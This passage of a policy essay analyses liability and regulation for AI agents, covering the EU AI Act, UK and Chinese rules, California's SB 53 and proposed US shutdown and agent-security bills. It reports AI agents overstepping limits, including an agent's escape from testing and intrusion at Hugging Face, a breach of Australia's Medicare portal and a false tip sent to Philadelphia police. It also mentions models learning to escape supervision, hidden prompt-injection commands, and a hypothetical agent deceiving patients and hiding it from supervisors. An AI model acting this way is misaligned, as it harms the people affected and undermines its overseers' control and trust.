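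Danaher's argument is persuasive for ventilators, but it covers few of the harms that agents cause. An agent that deletes a customer's photographs or fines a company for goods that arrived on time is not making a tragic choice. A patient's family may have no one to blame for the machine's choice, but they should still be able to find out how the machine made it.

### The law can decide who pays

Lawmakers can decide who bears a loss even when nobody is to blame for it. They can impose strict liability, as Europe's new law on defective products does, or set up a public fund. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return it stops most injured people from suing for compensation. Matthias himself mentioned taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

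A legal gap is therefore a choice by lawmakers, or at least an omission. A consumer may be unable to recover money that a defective agent sent to a swindler, because lawmakers left purely financial losses out of the directive. Prosecutors may be unable to use American hacking law against a careless developer, because Congress required intent. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for both rules, but the nature of learning machines did not force them to adopt either.

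Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. This removes some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, since no officer would be forced into the role. The promise could oblige the volunteer to explain a massacre and resign over it, but it could not make her guilty of one that she neither wanted nor could have prevented.

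That distinction matters most in criminal law. When a court convicts someone, it declares publicly that she did wrong, and if she did not, that declaration is false. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), magistrates had convicted a teacher because her tenants smoked cannabis, without her knowledge, in a farmhouse she rarely visited. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, presuming that Parliament intends to punish people without a guilty mind only when it makes that clear. A user whose agent commits fraud overnight, without any warning sign, is in much the same position as the teacher.

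Some crimes do not require proof of fault, but the penalties are usually small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. His fine was $250, and the court said he could have defended himself by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation. Imprisoning a careful developer would be much harder to justify.

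Victims may want somebody punished even when nobody is responsible. Danaher calls the absence of a suitable person to punish a *retribution gap*, and Nyholm notes that a tax or compulsory insurance would probably not satisfy these victims. A prosecutor might then charge whoever was nearest to the machine. It would be better to compensate victims generously than to punish someone who is not responsible.

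### Should an agent be a legal person?

The law could also place obligations on the agent itself by making it a *legal person*, which can hold rights and bear duties. A company is a legal person, so it can own a building, make a contract and lose a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang explain that AI systems are currently property. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out personhood for them. The European Parliament was more open to the idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused.

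Making agents legal persons would be convenient for victims. The law could require each agent to have its own money or insurance, and the box-maker could sue the agent without finding out which of the three companies had made the mistake. The box-maker could also hold the agent to a contract. The law has treated companies as persons for centuries, though they are no more capable of guilt than agents are.

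In Roman law, slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a creditor could claim the whole debt from the master if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the fund's value if the debt had arisen from managing the fund. An AI agent's fund might protect its owner in the same way. If a company gave its agent $10,000 and the agent caused a loss of $1 million, the victim would recover only 1% of the loss, while the company kept everything the agent had earned for it.

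The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the owner liable for whatever the fund did not cover. But then personhood would give victims little more than compulsory insurance could, and it would raise the awkward question of what rights the agent should have.

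### Duties without rights

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, makes a narrower proposal. It starts from the view that designers should build agents to refuse illegal actions. But strictly speaking, an agent cannot break the law today, because the law imposes duties on persons. LawAI would make agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. It takes no position on whether they should ever become legal persons, but says that duties would make it easier to grant them rights later. Opponents of personhood may see that as a reason to go no further.

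A simpler method would be to treat an agent's act as illegal whenever the same act by a human would break the law. This requires no new legal category, and lawyers already reason in a similar way about a king who is immune from prosecution. LawAI objects that the comparison will become strained, because no human can copy himself, erase his own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once. The method also would not work for rules written only for agents, since no human could break them.

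The most practical argument concerns employers' liability for their employees, which arises only when an employee has committed a wrong. An agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong, so a court cannot hold the business that runs it liable on that basis. Under LawAI's proposal, the court could find that an agent had defamed a stranger and make the business pay, even if the business had been careful.

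Lawmakers could reach the same result by directly requiring a business to pay when its agent does something that would be wrongful for an employee. They could also apply rules about agents to companies, for example by banning companies from operating an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers. The case for duties is therefore stronger in the long run than now, when most agents still do recognisably human work. Courts would also need a standard for agents' conduct. A careful human might take an hour to check a contract that an agent reads in two seconds, and it isn't obvious which should define reasonable care.

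Businesses might respond that the agent broke its own duty and they broke none of theirs. The rule on employers is a good answer, because under it the employee's wrong makes the employer liable. But a business would probably then claim that its agent had acted outside the scope of its work (a "frolic"). Lawmakers can block such arguments, as California did when AB 316 stopped defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. Any law that gives agents duties should also name the person or company that pays when an agent breaks them, even if the agent was pursuing an aim that nobody gave it.

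## What duties do regulatory regimes place on each party?

Companies that make and use agents already have some legal duties, though the agents themselves have none. Many of these duties apply before anyone is hurt, and a regulator can punish a company for breaking them even if no victim sues. For example, a recruitment firm that fails to keep its agent's logs may break the law even if the agent has never made a mistake. A compulsory spending limit could have helped the box-maker more than a lawsuit, because it would have stopped the order for 400,000 boxes, but few regimes require one.

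### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission treats an agent as an AI system that usually contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and for models both apply. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have further duties if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its failures could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider how autonomously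 they act and which tools they use. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and, under Article 55, report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A company that builds an agent on another company's model depends on information from the supplier. If the supplier withholds required information, the company can complain to the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

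The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and an agent's job usually determines whether it is one. The Act's list includes choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, some police work and running critical infrastructure. Systems that serve a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, are also high-risk. An agent that reclaimed overpaid benefits, as Robodebt's software did, would be on the list. The agent that fined the box-maker for late deliveries probably would not, because the list does not include penalties under government contracts.

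The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must use suitable data, write instructions, test the system's accuracy and security, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. The system must record events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it.

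The deployer must make that oversight work. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who must approve 600 decisions a day could reasonably say she lacks that support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its own logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

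Most AI systems are not high-risk. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements. An agent that deals with people must identify itself as an AI unless this is obvious, and companies must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI. A private user is not a deployer under the Act and so has none of a deployer's duties. Very little of the Act therefore applies to the purchasing agent that orders cardboard boxes, however much money it can spend.

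### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties, including testing and documentation. For example, a company might buy an agent to manage email and diaries, and its personnel manager might then use it to rank job applicants. The company would become the provider, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use that the seller never intended. The same rule applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

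The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but the Act requires it to cooperate with the new one. Under amendments adopted in July 2026, this cooperation includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. Like the other high-risk duties, this one will not apply before December 2027. The requirements are a sensible attempt to give customers the knowledge that makers hold.

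However, an original provider does not have to help if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Before the amendments became law, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) pointed out that companies outside the high-risk areas might be drawn into helping their customers comply, and called for limits. The exception protects a small software company from supporting uses it never wanted. But a seller could also use a single sentence in its terms to avoid handing over information that the employer urgently needs.

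A seller that advertises its agent for "any office task" would find it harder to rely on such a sentence. If recruitment falls within the agent's advertised purpose, the seller may have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but regulators will probably follow them.

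A company that retrains a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set the threshold at retraining that uses one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Few businesses that customise an agent will use close to that much.

### The new dates and the fines

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) explains that the high-risk duties could not sensibly start in August 2026, as planned, because technical standards and guidance were late and some countries were slow to set up their authorities. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the following timetable.

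| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on harmful practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
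| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

These duties don't apply to a high-risk system that was on sale before the relevant start date, unless its design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early. An agent may soon lose the exemption, though, because its maker may replace the underlying model every few months, and a regulator could treat a new model as a significant change.

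The amendments also change who enforces the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will be the only supervisor of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. That would generally include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while an agent that HubSpot builds on another company's model would usually remain under national authorities. The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data.

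Companies that use banned practices face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of a deployer's duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendments extend most of this relief to companies with up to 749 employees. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a maximum of €3 million for an ordinary breach, instead of €15 million. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order.

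### Where agents fit the Act badly

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers how the EU AI Act applies to nine kinds of agent, from customer service to healthcare. Most use the same basic design, a language model that can call tools. Yet an agent that screens CVs is subject to the full high-risk regime, while one that summarises meetings has only transparency duties. Regulating by use makes sense when a product has one use, but the maker of a general-purpose agent cannot know what each customer will do with it. Nannini and colleagues advise such makers either to exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and by technical means, or to build for the strictest use they can foresee.

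Nannini and colleagues also argue that telling an agent not to do something is not a security measure. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is only more text for the model, which may ignore it or follow a stranger's hidden command instead. An agent that summarises email should have no technical means of sending or deleting messages. The Act will require high-risk systems to resist such attacks, but it does not state that limits on an agent's actions must be enforced outside the model. Nannini and colleagues infer this from the requirement, and their reasoning is convincing.

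Human oversight has a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning may reward a model for escaping supervision, and a prompt may not undo that training. Reviewing a log is also little use if the agent has already sent the money. They conclude that a person must be able to step in before an agent takes an irreversible action with serious risks. To limit delays, they suggest holding only the steps that depend on the disputed action and letting the agent carry on with the rest. They cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented.

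The duty to disclose the use of AI does not always cover the people an agent affects. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that the notice must appear at the start of a person's first interaction, but an agent that interacts only with another machine need not give one. The box-maker's sales manager should learn that the purchasing agent is an AI if it emails her, but nobody has to tell her if it places the same order through the box-maker's website software.

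The most difficult problem is what Nannini and colleagues call *runtime behavioural drift*. European product law assumes that a maker assesses a product, sells it, and assesses it again if it makes a substantial modification. An agent can change without any such event. They distinguish three cases:

- An agent that picks from a documented set of tools, or uses information from earlier in a conversation, is behaving as its maker planned. This is not a modification if the original assessment covered it.
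- An agent that continues to train on its customers' data may become a substantially modified system if the assessment did not cover that training.
- An agent that builds up memories over months, or finds new ways to combine its tools, may gradually leave the range of behaviour that its maker assessed, and nobody may be able to say when.

They recommend saving dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. They conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if it can't trace how the agent's behaviour has drifted. They described this as the current legal position in April 2026, but the amendments have since given providers until at least December 2027 to comply. The reasoning should still hold then, because a provider that does not know how its agent has changed can hardly show that the agent still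 meets the requirements.

Nannini and colleagues find that no general European law requires the maker of an agent outside the high-risk list to make it safe before selling it. The general product safety law probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it deals with security, so a secure agent that harms people in normal operation can still comply. The compensation rules described earlier may help some victims afterwards.

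Data protection law fills part of the gap. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues believe is the first of its kind in the EU. Under the guidance, the organisation that decides why and how an agent uses personal data remains responsible, however autonomous the agent is. The guidance also adopts a practical test from computer security, under which an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. Many agents that manage a person's email do all three without oversight.

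### British rules and the knowledge they assume

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators apply the rules for each activity, such as banking or running an online platform, whatever technology a firm uses. Reed and colleagues argue that these rules assume that a firm knows the risks of its technology and can control them, that people make its decisions, and that it can explain afterwards what went wrong. These assumptions may all fail for a bank that buys an agent, because the bank did not train the model, does not choose each step, and cannot rely on the agent's account of its own reasoning.

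Some rules require a result. Under data protection law, an organisation must process personal data fairly and cannot excuse a failure by blaming its software. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority's scoring system had wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as possible fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument.

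British financial regulation also requires firms to achieve results, such as treating customers fairly, but regulators soften this duty by publishing guidance. A firm that follows the guidance may only have to correct its practices for the future. Reed and colleagues think the real standard is something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but does not make a firm answer for every failure.

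Financial regulation is unusual because it makes named people responsible for parts of a business. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, if a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if it proves that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system, which had left many customers unable to use their accounts. He had not made sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier doing the work. A manager who approves an AI agent because its seller says it is ready could be in a similar position.

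Personal responsibility gives someone senior a strong reason to ask questions before an agent goes live, but it doesn't ensure that they can get answers. The Mills Review, a 2026 study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), acknowledged that delegating work to agents may leave the regulator unable to identify who was really responsible. Reed and colleagues report that the review left this problem to future reform. If managers have to answer for things they cannot know, they may become another kind of moral crumple zone.

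The rules can also discourage firms from monitoring their agents for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm with little monitoring can plausibly say it knew nothing, while a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence against itself. A bank that finds bias in its lending agent, for example, may have to answer to several regulators at once, under financial, data protection and equality law. A regulator could weaken the incentive to avoid monitoring by treating poor monitoring as a breach in itself and reducing penalties for firms that report what they find.

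Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to suppliers. The FCA already makes firms obtain promises from companies that do important outsourced work for them, including access for auditors and cooperation with the regulator. Similar terms could cover agents, although sellers will resist promising much about behaviour they cannot predict. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company must test its resilience, assess itself every year and report incidents. In July, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services to banks, funded their research.

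They also suggest that a regulator should expect an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This is a workable starting point because judges and professionals already know how to assess human work, but it ignores scale. A clerk who misreads one form in a thousand spoils a few applications a year, while an agent with the same error rate could spoil thousands in a morning. A regulator should therefore consider how many people an error could affect as well as how often it occurs.

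Finally, they want regulators to monitor agents as they run instead of reading reports afterwards, and expect regulators to need their own AI for this. One reason is that many firms use the same few models. Their agents might all sell the same shares at once without the firms agreeing to it, and no single firm would see the pattern. A supervisor that relied on one of those models might share its blind spots, so regulators would be wise to use something else as a check.

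### Singapore's guidance and China's rules

Singapore's framework for agents, which its digital ministry announced in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's tools and data, and decide in advance which steps need human approval. It also recommends that they test agents before and after launch, and tell users what an agent can do and what users must still do themselves. It covers spending limits and approvals more directly than the AI Act does. The framework imposes no fine on companies that ignore it, but they remain responsible for their agents under Singapore's ordinary law, and a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would do.

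China has binding rules, but it wrote the main ones for systems that generate content. Its interim measures on generative AI have applied to services for the public since August 2023. A provider is responsible for what its service generates, as if it had produced the content itself. It must stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds people using the service for illegal activities, it must warn them, restrict or end their access, report them and keep records. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

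These rules are stricter than the AI Act on misuse by users, because they directly require the provider to act against users who misbehave. They also let the government control what people say, so they are a poor model for countries that protect free speech. They fit agents only partly. An agent's email to the box-maker is generated content, but its payment is an action, and the rules were not written with payments in mind.

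### California's SB 53 and federal preemption

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using models internally. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a company above the revenue threshold.

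SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. It therefore puts no duties on the shop that runs a purchasing agent or the start-up that sold it. It would not require even OpenAI to set a spending limit on an agent that orders boxes.

*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had passed no general preemption law by early December 2026. Companies must therefore keep complying with SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

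### Federal bills on shutdown and agent security

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in, would require certain developers to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down completely. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power and whose developers earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model, limit access to it or shut it down, depending on the danger. Companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model itself. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order.

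A shutdown power is worth having, but it would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could already stop its own test, but its staff saw an alert two weeks before the attack and decided to let the test continue. The bill's reporting rules might therefore achieve more than the shutdown power, because an outsider who learned of earlier escapes could have asked why the testing had resumed. A developer also cannot shut down copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.

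A second House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with organisations that use agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September. It would give NIST a year to write standards for checking what agents do, testing their security and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable list of all their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, but the bill would push businesses that want new federal contracts to meet them.

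An inventory matters because a company can't limit or stop an agent it doesn't know it has. Large contractors would probably demand the same standards from their own suppliers, which could spread them well beyond government. Sabin notes that Senator Warner's bill would go further and have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. She also reports that AI bills had made little progress in Congress. Like the Senate bills described earlier, these proposals will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

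### Two incidents that the victims learned of late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Information Age* reported that the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

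Neither delay is easy to punish under the main reporting rules. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A false tip that nobody acted on falls far below these thresholds, and the Medicare breach probably does too.

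European law probably would not cover the false tip either. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on reporting incidents that involve high-risk systems, which it treats separately from reports about models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk systems must ordinarily report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if it involves a death or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Those duties will not matter in practice until the high-risk rules take effect.

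Most of these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that discovers a false tip after two months and reports it the next day may still meet a 15-day deadline. Strict deadlines can reward companies for not looking for incidents, an incentive that Reed and colleagues identified in British regulation. Companies may also fear that a report will count against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage some companies to report, although victims' lawyers may still want to see the reports.

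The reports also don't reach everyone who needs them. Under SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for models, a developer reports to a public authority, but neither law gives it a general duty to warn the owner of a computer its agent has entered. Data breach laws usually put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, but that organisation cannot report an intrusion that only the agent's developer knows about.

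In October 2026 the White House demanded prompt reports of AI incidents. The demand influences companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but it does not by itself create a fine for reporting late. A better law would require developers to monitor agents that can reach outside systems, and to warn an affected organisation within a day or two of finding a likely intrusion. Full details could follow, as they do under the EU's rules on security weaknesses. The threshold should be low for warning the victim and higher for a formal report, because a regulator that received a report about every mistaken web form would soon stop reading them.

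### Who must do what

| Regime | Party | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; if it poses systemic risk, also test it and report serious incidents | Law, in force for new models |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk agent | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, test before sale, monitor afterwards | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
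| EU AI Act | Deployer of a high-risk agent | Follow instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs, suspend use if it appears dangerous | Law, same dates |
| EU AI Act | Provider of any agent that deals directly with people | Make sure people know that it is an AI, unless obvious | Law, in force |
| UK financial rules | Regulated firm and its senior managers | Achieve required results; managers take reasonable steps in their own areas | Law, in force |
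| UK critical third parties regime | Designated supplier | Test resilience, assess itself yearly, report incidents | Law, applies once the Treasury designates a supplier |
| Singapore's agent framework | Organisation that uses agents | Limit access, set approval points, test and monitor | Guidance |
| China's generative AI measures | Provider of a public service | Stop illegal output, act against users who break the law, report to the authorities | Law, in force |
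| California's SB 53 | Developer of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents; the largest also publish and follow a safety framework | Law, in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developer | Be able to shut models down, obey emergency orders, report incidents | Proposal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisation that uses agents | List its agents, verify their actions and keep tamper-proof logs | Proposal; standards voluntary for most |

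## Would different liability rules make the right party take care?

Regulators have to decide in advance what a careful company should do. Liability leaves that decision to the company but makes it pay for harm afterwards. Economists who study accident law judge a liability rule mainly by how it affects what people do before anyone gets hurt. By that standard, a rule that compensated the box-maker in full could still be bad if it gave nobody a reason to put a spending limit on the purchasing agent.

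### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, and nobody else has to pay to duplicate it.

Suppose the designer of the purchasing agent can add a spending limit for $50,000. If 10,000 shops use the agent, the limit costs $5 per shop. A shop guarding against the same mistake by itself might pay an employee $1,000 a year to check orders. The box-maker could call every customer who placed a large order, but every other supplier would have to do the same. The designer can therefore prevent the mistake at the lowest cost.

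The answer may be different for another mistake by the same agent. The shop may be about to close for repairs and need no boxes in January. Only the shop knows this, and it can tell the agent in a minute. Making the designer pay for every unwanted order would give the shop little reason to do so. When two parties should each have taken care, a court can divide the loss between them. But judges seldom know what each precaution would have cost, so the test is more useful to lawmakers writing a general rule than to a court deciding one case.

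### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million precaution would reduce that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would cut the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, from $10 million to $5 million. Because this $5 million reduction exceeds the precaution's cost, omitting the precaution is negligent under the *Carroll Towing* formula.

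Now suppose the company could pay only $100 million before going bankrupt. Under strict liability, the $2 million precaution would save it only 0.5% of $100 million, or $500,000, so it has no financial reason to take it. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Start-ups are the obvious examples, but a large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof.

A negligence rule gives the same company a stronger incentive to take the precaution, because a company that takes it owes nothing if the harm still happens. The precaution removes all of the company's expected liability instead of half.

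| Most the company can pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it spend the $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |

This advantage depends on courts noticing that the precaution was missing. If they noticed only half the time, the saving under negligence would fall by half, to the same amount as under strict liability.

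### Negligence and strict liability compared

If a company can pay for all the harm it causes, and courts judge precautions accurately, negligence and strict liability lead it to take the same care. The rules differ in how much risky activity they lead it to undertake. In this example, the precaution costs $2 million and leaves $5 million in expected harm. Suppose the agent would earn the company $4 million before these costs. Under negligence, the company takes the precaution, owes nothing for the remaining harm and makes $2 million, while other people bear the expected $5 million loss. Under strict liability, it would bear both costs and expect to lose $3 million, so it does not run the agent.

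A court could in theory find it negligent to run an AI agent at all, but Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts ask narrower questions in practice. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed well-established safety practices, which would give companies little reason to look for better ones.

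The two rules also require victims to prove different things. Under negligence, the box-maker would have to identify a precaution that the designer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the loss. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the loss, although strict product liability also requires a defect. This difference could decide many cases, because the records of a company's safety decisions are mostly on its own servers. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

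The law professor Anat Lior prefers strict liability for now. In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she compares an AI system to a tiger, whose owner is liable if it bites someone, however carefully he kept it. She expects the law to move towards negligence once developers have found what she calls the seat belts and airbags of AI. Companies would then bear the losses during the period when nobody knows which precautions work and they have the most to learn. Lior advises an insurance company, and insurers have an interest in both outcomes.

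### People who chose the agent and people who did not

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that the best rule depends on whether the victim chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces his lawyer with an AI tool has chosen to rely on it, unlike a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car or a patient whose doctor misses a tumour because an AI tool missed it.

People who choose an agent can protect themselves by checking its work or buying a better one. If they bore their own losses and knew the risks, they would have reason to be careful, and developers would have to compete on safety. But Herbosch doubts that users can know the risks of a complex agent, because even its developer can't fully predict its behaviour. He therefore favours holding developers strictly liable to these users, with less compensation for users who were careless. The law should require more care from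 customers the more a developer has told them about an agent's limits.

Outsiders should be able to claim against both the developer and the organisation that uses the agent (the deployer). If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, for example, making her bear the loss would achieve nothing, because she does not know that the car is driving itself. Herbosch would hold the developer strictly liable but judge the deployer by what it knew and how complex the agent was. In a simple case with a fully informed deployer, that standard could come close to strict liability.

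The box-maker is somewhere between the cyclist and the client, because it did not choose the agent but can call about an order that looks like a mistake. Comparative fault would keep its reason to call without making it responsible for the agent's design.

Herbosch also points out that some of an agent's benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose the agent that earns its company $4 million also saves the public $6 million. The total benefit of $10 million exceeds the $7 million cost, but strict liability would still stop the company from running it. Reducing the company's liability could solve this, but victims would then pay for a benefit that everyone enjoys. Herbosch suggests public subsidies or insurance schemes alongside strict liability. Weil also prefers subsidies, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on them.

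### Punishing near misses

Strict liability does not solve the problem of a company that cannot pay. To address this, Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that if an agent causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil imagines an agent that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the agent carried a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. Punitive damages would cover that expected loss, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

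This would require substantial changes to the law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. He argues that state courts or legislatures could remove the malice or recklessness requirement and that some precedents support high multiples, but a state cannot overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

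Juries would also have to estimate a tiny probability. If this jury had estimated 0.02%, the award would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, usually before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can study an actual failure with experts' help. That is a fair point about regulation, but a bad verdict may put a company out of business, while a regulator can correct a bad estimate the next year.

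The example also ignores how likely a dangerous agent is to cause a near miss that someone takes to court. If only one in ten did, a $2 billion award would cost companies an average of $200 million per dangerous agent, a tenth of the risk they had created. To match that risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which few companies could pay.

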